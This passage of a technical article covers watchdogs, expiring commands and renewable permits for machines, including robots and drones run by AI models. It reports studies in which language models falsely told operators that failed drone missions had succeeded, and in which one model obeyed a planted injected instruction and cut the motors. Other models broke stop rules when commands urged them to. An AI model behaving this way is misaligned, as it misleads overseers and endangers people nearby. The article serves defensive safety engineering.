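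However, radio links rarely lose messages independently. A steel shelf blocks the signal for as long as the robot is behind it, and a robot that moves between wireless access points can lose contact while it switches. Ding and colleagues kept their robot within range of one access point, which removed the switching delay. If the link loses 1 percent of heartbeats overall, but after one loss the next heartbeat has a 50 percent chance of being lost too, the chance of n losses in a row is p × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. For five losses this is 0.0625 percent, more than six million times the estimate for independent losses.

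| Losses in a row before a trip | Approximate watchdog time | Trips if losses are independent | Trips if losses come in bursts | Travel at 1.5 m/s before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 ms | 1.7 a day | 2,160 a day | 23 cm |
| 4 | 200 ms | 1 in 58 days | 1,080 a day | 30 cm |
| 5 | 250 ms | 1 in 16 years | 540 a day | 38 cm |

The burst figures assume the same 1 percent loss, but grouped into 8,640 bursts a day with an average length of two heartbeats. A quarter of the bursts last for three or more. Each additional missed heartbeat that the watchdog tolerates only halves the number of trips. Both sets of figures assume that the robot restarts immediately after each trip. If the whole 1 percent came as one-second blackouts, there would be 864 a day, and each would trip any watchdog with a timeout shorter than a second.

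An engineer therefore needs to record how long gaps last on the actual link, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to their length. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International permits wireless PROFIsafe only where the link is reliable enough to avoid nuisance trips. Ding and colleagues left the nuisance-trip rate and the watchdog's margin for lost messages to a later study.

If the gaps last longer than a safe watchdog timeout, the machine can respond in stages. The cart could slow to 0.3 meters per second after two missed heartbeats and stop only if another second passes without a heartbeat. It would travel 30 centimeters in that second, compared with 1.5 meters at full speed, and most short gaps would end before it had to stop.

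### Clementine, Toyota and Waterfall

Clementine was a US military spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994 and then set off for an asteroid. According to NASA, a computer problem on May 7 caused a thruster to fire until the propellant was gone. The timeout meant to limit each firing was software on the same computer, so it stopped when the computer froze. Ganssle reports that controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally closed the valves, but by then the spacecraft was spinning 80 times a minute.

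Clementine's processor had a built-in hardware watchdog, but the team left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing (1995)* (1997) describes an unnamed mission whose details closely resemble Clementine's. That team planned an independent watchdog but lacked the resources to build it. They also wrote a patch for a faulty countdown timer but left it out of a software update. Clementine was short of time too, launching less than two years after approval with some of its software still unwritten or untested, according to the National Academies' *Mission Implementation*.

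Engineers on a later asteroid mission, NEAR, learned from this and built their watchdog in hardware. The Aerospace Corporation reports that NEAR's computer also crashed and fired the thrusters thousands of times. The watchdog cut off each firing at once, and the spacecraft survived. The comparison is strong evidence for using a timer that doesn't depend on the computer it monitors, but weaker evidence that switching on Clementine's built-in watchdog would have saved the mission, because the software team thought a simple watchdog might not have caught that crash.

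In 2013, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which a Camry sped out of control and a passenger died. The car's watchdog was running, but Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a routine driven by a hardware clock reset the watchdog's timer and would keep doing so even if other tasks died, including one that helped control the throttle. Toyota denied that its electronics had caused the crash and settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

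A NASA team studied Toyota's throttle system for the US road-safety regulator and reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that explained the reports of dangerous acceleration. It cautioned that such a complex system could not be proved free of such faults. Barr testified that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory was protected against corrupted data. Their main findings are compatible, because Barr described a way the watchdog could miss a dead task, and NASA did not find a case where such a fault had made a car accelerate. A dead task leaves no trace once the computer restarts, so nobody could confirm from the car that one had caused the crash.

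In the 2003 accident near Waterfall, the train driver probably lost consciousness soon after leaving the station, with the power at maximum, and his weight held down the dead man's pedal. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that the train overturned at about 117 kilometers per hour on a curve signposted at 60. The driver and six passengers died.

The pedal resembled a windowed watchdog, except that it measured force instead of time. Too little or too much pressure applied the brakes, so a driver who slumped heavily onto the pedal should have stopped the train. But once a driver had pressed the pedal into position with 84 to 96 newtons, it stayed there until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The investigators asked volunteers of the driver's size to act unconscious in a simulator. The legs of anyone over 110 kilograms could hold the pedal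 down without effort, and the driver weighed about 118 kilograms.

The railway had known of the problem for years. In 1988 an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal, and in 1991 the manufacturer calculated that a driver would have to weigh more than 115 kilograms for this to happen. Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flagstick under the desk. The investigators found wear marks consistent with this in all 29 cars they sampled at random, although maintenance staff may have made some of the marks.

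Newer trains in the region had a vigilance control, which applies the brakes unless the driver operates the controls or responds to a warning within a set time. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action and the final signal before the crash. A study for the official commission of inquiry concluded that the type of vigilance control on the region's intercity trains would have stopped the train in time. The investigators still advised against relying on it alone because a train elsewhere could reach a dangerous speed before the shortest warning cycle ended. Many German trains require the driver to release the pedal briefly every 30 seconds. After accidents in which drivers fell asleep but the pedal still registered a response, East Germany's railway added a light that came on at random and that the driver had to acknowledge, as in a question-and-answer watchdog.

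At Waterfall, a heavy weight resting on the pedal was enough to maintain the signal. In Barr's account of the Toyota software, a ticking clock was enough to kick the watchdog. Neither signal showed that control was healthy. Clementine's timeout failed because it ran on the computer that froze.

A robot controlled by an AI model can have either weakness. To avoid them, its watchdog should run on separate hardware, and its software should send a heartbeat only after a full cycle in which a new camera image arrives, the model responds to it, and the joints move as directed. Then, if the model froze, a program could not keep the arm running by replaying the model's last response.

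## Commands that expire

A heartbeat shows that a controller is running, but not that its commands still suit the situation. Suppose a model detects a clear aisle but takes three seconds to produce a command for a cart to drive forward, and a forklift pulls into the aisle in the meantime. The heartbeats are on time and the command is new, but it is based on data that is three seconds old. Command expiry limits the danger of acting on outdated data.

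Even a short delay can make a command fail. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot arm that had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 meters per second. The arm's controller was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It succeeded in 71.5 percent of attempts with no delay and in 40.5 percent with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The success rate for grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5 to 74 percent. When the target hardly moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

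The right expiry time therefore depends on how fast things change around the machine. A rough upper limit is the task's error tolerance divided by the speed of whatever is moving. The bowl had to land within about 3 centimeters of the plate's center, so at 0.1 meters per second the limit is 0.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second crosses a half-meter safety margin in about the same time.

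The start of the countdown also matters. If the software stamps each command with the time of sending, a half-second limit accepts the cart's command, because the count leaves out the three seconds the model spent computing. The cart can reject the command if the stamp is instead the time of the camera image. Both stamps require the two computers' clocks to agree. Counting from arrival avoids that problem but misses any delay on the way.

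### Timeouts in ROS 2

In each control cycle, the standard ROS 2 controller for differential-drive carts (which steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds) compares the timestamp on the latest velocity command with the current time. If the command is more than 0.5 seconds old, the default limit, the controller sets the speed to zero. If the timestamp is blank, the controller uses the arrival time instead, so a command that spent two seconds in a network queue looks new.

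The standard controller for arm movements receives a whole trajectory at once, and its command timeout is off by default. Even when an engineer turns the timeout on, the countdown begins only at the end of the trajectory, so an arm with a 30-second trajectory can keep moving for 30 seconds after its sender has crashed.

ROS 2 also has three time settings for the messages themselves, all unlimited by default:

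- **Deadline** is the longest expected gap between messages. If a gap is longer, ROS 2 can notify the sender and the receiver.
- **Lifespan** is how long a message stays valid between sending and delivery. ROS 2 silently discards a message that outlives it.
- **Liveliness** is how long a sender may go without a sign of life before ROS 2 treats it as gone. On the automatic setting, the communication layer produces these signs itself, so they can continue after the code that writes the commands has frozen.

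None of the three stops a motor by itself. Lifespan has no effect on a command that has already reached the controller, but it is useful after an interruption. If a radio link stalls for two seconds, the controller's own timeout stops the cart. When the link then delivers a backlog of 40 commands, a lifespan of 0.2 seconds discards all but the last four or so.

### Zero, hold or default

When a command expires, the actuator can go to zero, hold the last value or return to a default. Which is safe depends on what the command controls.

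| Actuator and command | Zero | Hold the last value | Return to a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart wheels: speed | The cart stops | The cart keeps driving | The cart creeps at a preset speed |
| Arm joint: target angle | The joint swings to its zero angle | The arm stays where it is | The arm moves to a parking position, perhaps through a person |
| Gripper: closing force | The object falls | The grip stays the same | The gripper applies a preset force |
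| Insulin pump: dose rate | Insulin stops | An unusual dose continues | The patient's normal rate resumes |

Insulin pumps show why an expiring command needs a default to return to. OpenAPS is an open-source system that people with type 1 diabetes first built for themselves. A small computer reads a glucose sensor about every five minutes and adjusts the pump's background dose by setting a temporary rate, commonly for 30 minutes. The pump times the temporary rate itself, so if the computer crashes or goes out of range, that rate expires and the pump returns to the rate programmed for the patient.

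Zero would be a poor choice here, because going without insulin for several hours can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Holding the last value could be worse, since too much insulin can make a person unconscious. The 30-minute limit keeps the error small. If a patient's normal rate is one unit an hour, a temporary rate of three adds at most one extra unit after the computer fails. Because the computer normally renews the rate every five minutes, it can also miss several updates in a row without affecting the dose.

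Expiry works only for commands that take effect gradually. Some versions of OpenAPS also give small extra doses all at once, and a timer can't undo a dose that has already been delivered. The software compensates by reducing the background rate for a while afterward. The default rate that the pump returns to when a command expires can also be wrong, for example if the patient is exercising and needs less insulin than usual.

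Eight Sleep's beds had no comparable fallback. The company sells mattress covers that heat and cool the sleeper and bases that raise part of the bed, all controlled by an app through its cloud servers. During the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, owners reported that their beds were stuck too hot or in a raised position and that the app could not change them. The company apologized and soon added a mode that lets the app control the bed over Bluetooth when the cloud is unreachable. The exact fault in each bed is unclear because the accounts come mostly from owners' posts and the company's statements, but they fit a device that holds its last value.

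Holding the last setting was reasonable for the raised base, since a bed that moves by itself could trap somebody's arm. It was a bad choice for the heater, which could have returned to a neutral temperature after an hour without contact. Both needed a local control that worked without the cloud. The pump has its own timer and default, and buttons that the patient can press.

### Robots that run out of actions

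Many robot models produce a block of future movements at a time, and the robot works through them from a queue. If the model freezes or the network fails, the robot can act only until the queue is empty, which sets a time limit without an extra timer.

*SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that produces actions in blocks of 50. At 30 actions a second, a block lasts about 1.7 seconds. In the simplest arrangement, which the team used in its real-robot tests, the robot finishes a block before it takes a new picture, then stands idle while the model computes the next block. The team also built a version that requests the next block early, when the share of actions left in the queue falls below a threshold. To keep the queue from running out, the threshold has to be at least the model's delay, counted in actions, divided by the length of the block. A delay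 of half a second is 15 actions, so the robot should request the next block by the time 30 percent of the current one remains.

To save computation, the early-request version also skips observations that look like repeats, comparing only the positions of the robot's joints. If the robot has barely moved, the system could therefore skip an image in which a person has just appeared, until the queue runs out and the model must process the latest observation.

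Robots differ in what they do when the queue runs out. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed wheeled robot that holds its target position until a new block of actions arrives. The queue and motor control stay on the robot even when the model runs on a remote server, so the hold still works if the network fails. Unlike the emergency stops described earlier, the hold has no latch. The robot resumes as soon as new actions arrive, so anyone who reaches toward it while it waits needs some other protection.

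An empty queue often interrupts a robot that has to keep moving. In *LiveVLN*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed a walking robot that followed written directions using a navigation model called NaVIDA. The robot waited 1.09 seconds on average each time its queue emptied, and waiting took up 30.5 percent of each trip. The team's software, also called LiveVLN, computes the next actions while the robot carries out the current ones, and it reduced the average waiting time by 72.8 percent.

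LiveVLN releases only as many actions as the robot needs to keep moving. It averages the model's recent delays, adds a safety margin, and releases the shortest run of actions that covers the total. With an average delay of 0.9 seconds, a margin of 0.2 seconds and actions that take 0.4 seconds each, it would release three. It can still revise the remaining actions as new pictures arrive. If the next update is late, the robot may take one backup action that the software has already checked, provided that this action covers the delay, and otherwise it stops.

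### How long a block should be

*DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a robot has to wait. The model produces 20 actions per block at 25 actions a second, so a block covers 0.8 seconds. Computing a block takes 0.226 seconds, or about 6 control steps, so its first 6 actions are out of date when it arrives. The robot discards them and has 14 left.

The model immediately starts on the next block, which takes another 6 steps, so the 14 usable actions are more than enough. In general, a block of n actions with a delay of m steps leaves n − m usable actions, which have to last for m steps. The robot therefore never waits if n ≥ 2m. With 20 actions, it starts waiting once the total delay exceeds 10 steps.

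Xie and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding extra delay. The waiting times in the table follow from the formula.

| Extra delay (steps) | Total delay (steps) | Usable actions on arrival | Wait for the next block | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | None | 47.06% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | None | 47.06% |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 4 steps (0.16 s) | 44.44% |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 steps (0.32 s) | 41.94% |

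Success fell only after the waiting began. Two differences may explain why a short delay greatly reduced success in the bowl and plate test. The arm in that test paused during every computation, and π0.5 had learned from scenes in which nothing moved, while DynamicVLA had trained on moving objects.

When the team stopped discarding expired actions and let the robot carry out each block from its beginning, success fell from 47.06 to 39.72 percent. Discarding by time is also safer than relying on the queue to empty. If the robot's own software hangs for ten seconds and then recovers, a plain queue continues with its old actions, while a queue that checks the time discards them.

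A longer block makes waiting less likely, but the robot also moves for longer without a new picture. Wen and colleagues calculate the average age of the picture each action is based on as (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where H is the number of actions the robot carries out from each block and L is the delay. At 20 steps a second and a delay of 2 steps, blocks of 5 actions give an average age of 0.2 seconds. Blocks of 50 give 1.3 seconds, and the last action is based on a picture more than 2.5 seconds old, which is enough time for a person to walk four meters.

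The block length also sets how long a robot keeps moving after its model fails. If DynamicVLA crashed just after delivering a block, the robot would have 14 actions left, or 0.56 seconds of movement. It would also keep moving if an operator stopped the model, unless the stop command emptied the queue.

### Eleven models flying drones

A language model that decides when to send each command also cannot measure time. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected language models to two widely used drone autopilots through a program called DroneServer. The models could call 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a point. DroneServer checked every call, and the autopilot kept the aircraft stable. The study covers 1,010 simulated flights and 27 real ones in netted cages. The main simulations used eleven models, counting one twice because it flew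 both with and without reasoning.

The simplest mission was to climb to 20 meters, hold for about ten seconds and land. All 110 flights in the main test reached the height and landed, but only 26 held for between 8 and 12 seconds. The holds ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and 53 lasted less than 8 seconds.

The errors came from the models, not the autopilots. A model can wait only by calling another function, such as a drone status check. The median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and turns had no maximum length. At those medians, five status checks would take 3 seconds with the fastest model and more than 15 with the slowest. Ramos Silva and Burke propose adding a timestamp to every status reply and a wait function timed by the server.

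These errors changed the study's overall result. Including the hold time in the scoring cut the number of models that passed at least 90 percent of their routine missions from eight of eleven to one on one autopilot, and from seven to three on the other. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the researchers re-flew some failed trials after fixing their own software but never replaced a passing one. A simple script with no model flew eight missions on the first autopilot and passed them all with exact timing.

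The models were also unreliable at detecting when a command had finished. In 62 of the 124 failed flights, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 23 of those, the server had sent a true but misleading message, usually "success" when it had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. In 5, the server's message was false, and in 34, no server message supported the model's report. A server reply that distinguishes "accepted" from "arrived" would remove one cause of these errors.

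DroneServer also checks how old the drone's reported position and status are. If they are out of date, the server refuses commands that start a movement or add energy, such as a climb. It still accepts commands that recover the aircraft, such as landing or returning to the launch point. Blocking every command would be dangerous because a drone in flight has limited battery.

An expiring confirmation code gave no protection in tests with a simulated drone. Before carrying out a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server sent the model a one-time code that was valid only briefly and only for that command. When researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, one model, with its reasoning turned off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, each time with the drone on the ground. The code's short life made no difference because the model could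 read it and reply at once. Limits the model could not influence worked much better. The server refused all 62 attempts to fly outside the permitted area.

In the study's longest flight, by contrast, commands did not expire when the script that sent them disconnected. The script sent a complete survey to DroneServer, which flew it for 37.8 minutes and completed all 19 steps, although the script was disconnected for four minutes. In another test, the server completed 27 of 28 steps after the researchers killed the script partway through. No model took part in either flight. When a model supervised a long mission, three of nine attempts passed.

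The survey continued because the server held the whole plan and stayed in contact with the drone. That makes sense for a survey, where a brief disconnection is no reason to abandon the flight. But a complete plan is a very long block of actions, and disconnecting the script does not end it. Someone who wants to end it early has to send a stop. The boundary of the permitted area and the autopilot's own responses to a lost link or a low battery matter more in such a flight.

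### Models that have to obey a stop rule

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested giving models clear rules about when to stop a humanoid robot, an approach an engineer might hope would make separate timers unnecessary. The five rules included a halt when a person was within half a meter, a stop when the camera disconnected, and a speed limit of 30 percent when a person was within one meter. The models received 100 commands per session with made-up sensor readings, and some commands urged them to break the rules.

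Each model completed five sessions with its full conversation history and five in which the software kept only recent messages and a short summary.

| Model | Violations with full history | Violations with shortened history | Median response time with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 5.9 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 4.9 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 4.4 s |
| qwen3:8b, on a local computer | 156 | 51 | 1.3 s |

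These models are small and, by late 2026, old. Newer ones may follow the rules better, and a repeat of the test in a physics simulation found no violations by Claude or Gemini. The slow response times are harder to attribute to the models' size and age. The benchmark allows 500 milliseconds to stop after the camera disconnects, and even the fastest model, which also broke the most rules, took more than twice as long. The drone study's newer models needed at least 0.6 seconds for a typical turn, and they took two turns to stop by cutting the motors.

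Some of the errors came from expired information. With its full history, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after the camera reconnected, because it relied on the earlier report that the camera was off. It also sent movement commands without checking the battery again after the charge had run low. Shortening the history fixed the camera error, but it also removed the early exchanges in which the model had set a pattern of checking its sensors, and the model broke the speed limit near people more often.

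In an early test, Gemini left the robot unresponsive by calling the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn. The researchers then limited each turn to 20 function calls, and the limit took effect on 21 turns in the later sessions. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a watchdog outside the model has to limit these loops, and that ordinary code should enforce the fixed limits on distance, speed and battery charge.

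### What code beneath the model has to time

A model that takes three seconds per turn cannot renew a cart's velocity command in time if the command expires after half a second, so the cart would spend most of its time stopped. A longer expiry would keep the cart moving between turns, but the model could not respond to changes around the cart during that time.

The solution is to have the model decide less often, choosing only a goal, such as which shelf a cart should drive to. Ordinary code turns the goal into velocity commands 20 times a second, each with a short expiry, and sends them only while the cart's own sensors show a clear path. The goal also needs an expiry, perhaps 30 seconds, or the code would keep driving the cart toward it long after the model had crashed.

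Code beneath the model then has to keep time for several other things:

- **The age of the picture.** The gate rejects a goal or movement if the camera image behind it is too old, however recently the model replied.
- **Waits and holds.** The model asks for a ten-second hold, and code counts the ten seconds.
- **Stops.** Code compares distance, speed and battery charge with their limits in every control cycle and acts without asking the model.
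- **The model's turn.** Code ends a turn that takes too long or makes too many function calls, and puts the machine in its safe state.
- **The pause after an expiry.** A robot arm can hold its position for a few seconds while it waits for new actions. If none arrive, code applies the brakes and requires a person to restart the arm.

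## Permits that lapse unless renewed

Watchdogs and expiring commands can't stop a model that keeps sending unwanted commands on time. A renewable permit, or lease, can.

### How a lease works

Leases come from file storage. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, wanted workstations to keep copies of shared files without ever using an outdated one. Their scheme has four parts:

- **Grant.** The server sends a workstation a copy of a file. It promises that for a set time, say ten seconds, nobody will change the file unless the workstation approves.
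- **Term.** During those ten seconds, the workstation can open its copy as often as it likes without asking.
- **Renewal.** After that, it has to extend the lease before it opens the copy again, and it receives the new version if the file has changed. It can also ask for an extension early.
- **Expiry.** When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If it can't reach one, it waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change.

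A warehouse could manage an aisle the same way. A traffic computer gives a cart a 30-second permit to drive in the aisle. A forklift can enter once the cart confirms that it has left or the permit expires.

Suppose the cart requests a renewal and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, so that the old permit still stands, or the reply may have been lost after the traffic computer granted more time. The cart can't distinguish these cases, so it must treat the permit as not renewed and stop when the old one ends. The traffic computer must treat every permit it sent as received, and keep the forklift out until the latest one has expired. Whichever message was lost, the two vehicles never share the aisle, and at worst it stands empty for a while.

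The same caution applies when the issuer crashes, because a restarted server may have lost its record of which leases it granted. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server stores only the longest term it has ever granted, and after a restart it waits that long before allowing any change. With ten-second leases, this adds ten seconds to recovery.

Short terms added little traffic in a trace of file use on V, a research operating system. Ten-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep copies current to a tenth of what checking at every use would cause, and the server's total traffic was only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired. The trace covered a single computer rebuilding one program, so the figures won't carry over to a fleet of robots. But short terms worked because lengthening a term saves little once it is long compared with the gap between uses, and that probably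 holds for robots too.

### Expiry compared with revocation

A revocation message withdraws authority early and can take effect within a fraction of a second, but only if it arrives. Expiry can take up to the permit's full term, but it doesn't need a working link.

The Andrew file system, a contemporary of the V system, relied on revocation. Its server notified workstations when a file changed, but if it couldn't reach one, it allowed the change anyway. Gray and Cheriton point out that the workstation could then go on using the old version until it next contacted the server, which it did at least every ten minutes. This is a nuisance when the file is a document, but a cart that worked this way could drive through an aisle up to ten minutes after somebody had closed it.

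The two methods also give the issuer different information. If the cart acknowledges a revocation, the traffic computer can send in the forklift at once, but if the cart doesn't answer, the computer can't determine whether the cart has stopped. After the permit expires, the computer can treat the aisle as free without a reply from the cart, provided that the cart stops when its own timer runs out. Most practical schemes therefore send a revocation and fall back on expiry if no acknowledgement arrives. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the credentials of software agents, which the next section covers.

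### When the holder has to stop

The cart and the traffic computer have to agree on when a permit ends, although each has its own clock. Suppose the cart sends a request when its clock reads 0. The traffic computer receives it 0.2 seconds later and grants a permit for 30 seconds from that moment. The reply takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the cart.

The permit expires on the traffic computer at 30.2 seconds. If the cart starts counting when the reply arrives, at 0.5 seconds, it drives until 30.5, and the forklift may also be in the aisle for the last 0.3 seconds. If the cart counts from when it sent the request, it stops at 30.0. The traffic computer can grant the permit only after the cart requests it, so this rule is safe however long the messages take.

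Gray and Cheriton instead subtract an estimate of the delay. The holder's usable term is

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the message's travel time, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If the delay exceeds the term, the usable term is zero and the lease is worse than none, because others have to wait for it to end and the holder gets nothing from it.

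Only two kinds of clock error are dangerous: a fast clock at the issuer, which ends the permit too soon, and a slow clock at the holder, which ends it too late. The opposite errors merely make the holder stop early. The clocks don't have to show the same time either, since the issuer can send the term as a length. They only have to run at nearly the right rate. If each can be wrong by a fraction ρ, the holder has to stop when its own clock has counted

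L × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where L is the granted term. For a 30-second permit and clocks that gain or lose one part in 10,000, which is poor for quartz, the answer is 29.994 seconds. Six milliseconds of margin is enough.

A clock that jumps is a much bigger problem. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking scheme for the database Redis, notes that Redis timed its expiries with the computer's time-of-day clock. That clock can jump by minutes when an administrator or a time server corrects it. If the cart's clock jumps back five minutes, its 30-second permit lasts five and a half minutes. The holder should use a monotonic clock, which only counts forward. The designer still has to choose the right one, because the usual monotonic clock on Linux stops counting while the computer is suspended, whereas CLOCK_BOOTTIME keeps going.

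### The residual window for a 30-second permit

For a permit, the residual window is

W = remaining term + clock error + stopping time

Suppose the cart renews its 30-second permit every ten seconds and needs half a second to brake. A supervisor decides to withdraw the permit, but the link has failed and no message can reach the cart. If she decides just after a renewal, the permit has 30 seconds left and the cart stops 30.5 seconds after her decision. If she decides just before the next renewal was due, the permit has 20 seconds left and the cart stops after 20.5 seconds. The clock error is too small to change these figures.

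A 30-second permit limits how long the cart can keep moving after a mistake or a lost connection. At 1.5 meters per second, the cart could still travel 45 meters in that time, so the permit can't replace an emergency stop. If the forklift is allowed to enter as soon as the permit expires, the cart also has to start braking half a second before then.

| Term and renewal interval | Residual window | Longest travel at 1.5 m/s | Renewals per second for 1,000 carts |
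|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s, every 1 s | 2.5–3.5 s | 5 m | 1,000 |
| 30 s, every 10 s | 20.5–30.5 s | 45 m | 100 |
| 300 s, every 100 s | 200.5–300.5 s | 450 m | 10 |

The renewal interval also determines which radio failures the cart can ride out. After a renewal at 0 seconds, it asks again at 10 and at 20. If both requests fail, the one at 30 comes too late. An outage shorter than ten seconds can catch only one request, so it does no harm, while a slightly longer one may catch two and stop the cart. Retrying every second after a failure is an easy improvement. The cart then has until about 29 seconds to get a request through, and can survive an outage of 19 seconds whenever it begins. (The chance of such outages depends on how losses cluster, as with the watchdog heartbeats described earlier.)

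A renewable permit doesn't restrain a model if the issuer approves every request automatically. It then works only as a slow heartbeat signal, showing that the model is still sending requests. Renewal has to depend on something the model can't supply, such as a supervisor's confirmation or a check of the cart's recent behavior by separate software. Since it's impractical for a person to confirm every 30 seconds, a designer could use two permits. A person renews one at the start of each shift, and software renews the other every 30 seconds while the first is valid.

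### A holder that sleeps past expiry

A holder can obey every rule above and still act on an expired permit. Kleppmann describes a bug, which the database HBase once had, where a program obtains a lease on a file and then freezes. Many programs pause to clear unused memory, usually for an instant but occasionally for minutes. The lease expires during the pause, and a second program obtains a new one and writes to the file. The first program then resumes, with no sign that time has passed, and overwrites the second program's work.

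Checking the clock just before each write doesn't help, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. Even if the program doesn't freeze, the network can delay the message. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which the network held some packets for about 90 seconds. A write sent before its lease ended could have arrived a minute after.

His remedy is to give each new lease a higher number. The first program holds lease 33 and the second holds lease 34. Each sends its number with every write, and the storage server records the highest it has seen. When the first program resumes and sends a write marked 33, the server has already accepted a write marked 34, so it rejects the older number. Engineers call these numbers fencing tokens. etcd, a database that many systems use for coordination, comes with a small demonstration in which storage rejects a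 client whose lease has expired.

Redlock's author, Salvatore Sanfilippo, replied that people mostly need such locks when the shared resource can't check anything. A motor is one such resource. It can't compare numbers, so a gate in front of it has to compare them and store the highest one where it will survive a restart.

Fencing numbers protect a permit's second holder from late commands sent by the first. But if an operator stops a machine by withdrawing an AI model's permit and giving it to nobody, no command with a higher number arrives, and the gate would accept a late command marked 33. The gate therefore needs its own timer as well. Alternatively, the issuer can send number 34 straight to the gate, but that revocation message can get lost.

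When the timer is in the gate, the permit expires on time even if the holder is frozen, slow or dishonest. *AI-Paging* (Chraiti and Saimler, 2026) uses this arrangement for AI services on mobile networks. The network directs a user's traffic to a particular model only while a lease is valid, and removes the route when the lease expires. The user's device has no control over this. To move a user to another server, the network obtains the second lease before it gives up the first, and limits how long the two can overlap. The overlap is harmless for a chat service, but two controllers with valid permits for the same robot arm could send it in opposite directions, so the arm's old permit has to end before the new one starts.

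### Movement authorities for trains

Railways have long used permits that lapse. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a trackside computer called the radio block center sends each train a movement authority, which allows it to run to a particular point. Equipment on the train calculates where braking must begin and brakes if the driver doesn't. The permit runs out by distance, so a train that receives no further authority will stop at the end of its current one.

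To keep moving at full speed, the train has to obtain an extension before it reaches the braking point. ERTMS Users Group's *Overall ETCS* (2024), an engineering guide from the railways that operate the system, says the request has to be early enough to allow for radio delay in both directions, the time to set the points and signals ahead, and processing at each end. It suggests allowing extra time because drivers slow down when their display shows the end approaching.

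A lost request can leave a train stranded. The train treats a request as sent even if the radio connection failed at that moment, and one setting prevents it from ever repeating a request. If a request is lost under that setting, the train waits for an authority that the center never received a request for. The guide advises centers to send every train the right repeat settings as soon as it connects.

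An authority can cover many kilometers, and something may go wrong on the line before the train gets there. A second limit covers this case. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry in the EU rail agency's vocabulary, defines the setting of that name as the maximum time without a safe message from the center before the train reacts. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, gives three possible reactions, depending on the national settings:

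- **Train trip.** The train makes an emergency stop, and the driver has to follow a set procedure before moving again.
- **Service brake.** The train brakes normally. The brakes release if a new valid message arrives, or once the train has stopped. If it stops without receiving a new authority, the old one shrinks to the train's current position, and the driver needs the signaller's permission to go on.
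- **No reaction.** The train continues to the end of its authority.

The timer doesn't apply in stretches that the railway has marked as having no radio coverage. At 300 kilometers per hour, a train with a 20-second limit would travel almost 1.7 kilometers before it began to brake, and it would need several more kilometers to stop.

If the signaller wants to give the track ahead to another train, the signalling computers have to allow for the first train's time limit and the braking that follows, just as Gray and Cheriton's server waits for a lease to expire. Where a country has chosen "no reaction", waiting doesn't establish that the train has stopped, so the center has to treat the track as occupied up to the end of the authority.

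The signaller can also withdraw an authority actively, and ETCS has several messages for doing so:

| Message | Effect on the train |
|---|---|
| Unconditional emergency stop | Stops at once and can't move until the center revokes the order |
| Conditional emergency stop | Stops at a given point, but ignores the order if it has already passed that point |
| Shortened authority | Has to stop at a nearer point, with forced braking if it is already close |
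| Cooperative shortening | Accepts the nearer point only if it can still stop there |
| Speed limit of zero on a stretch of track | Brakes on or near that stretch but keeps its authority, so it can restart more easily |

Cooperative shortening works much like a server's request for a leaseholder's approval. Once the train accepts the new end point, it won't use the track beyond that point, so the center can release that track without waiting for a timer to expire.

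The ERTMS Users Group describes a weakness in the contact timer. Every message from the center restarts it, whatever the message contains. If patchy radio coverage blocks an emergency stop message but a later routine message gets through, the timer restarts and the train keeps going. The group recommends that the center send no routine messages until the train has acknowledged the emergency message. Then, if the radio has failed, the timer will run out and the train will brake.

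A robot controller should renew a permit only when it receives a message that explicitly grants more time. If any packet from the supervisor's computer counts as a renewal, a status query could extend a permit that the supervisor has just tried to withdraw.

### Radios that give way to the Navy

In the United States, the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) lets commercial networks share the frequencies from 3,550 to 3,700 megahertz with military radar, including radar on Navy ships. The radios can't determine whether a ship needs the channel, so a central database, the Spectrum Access System, controls which of them may transmit. A network of sensors alerts the database when a radar appears, according to a NIST presentation on the service.

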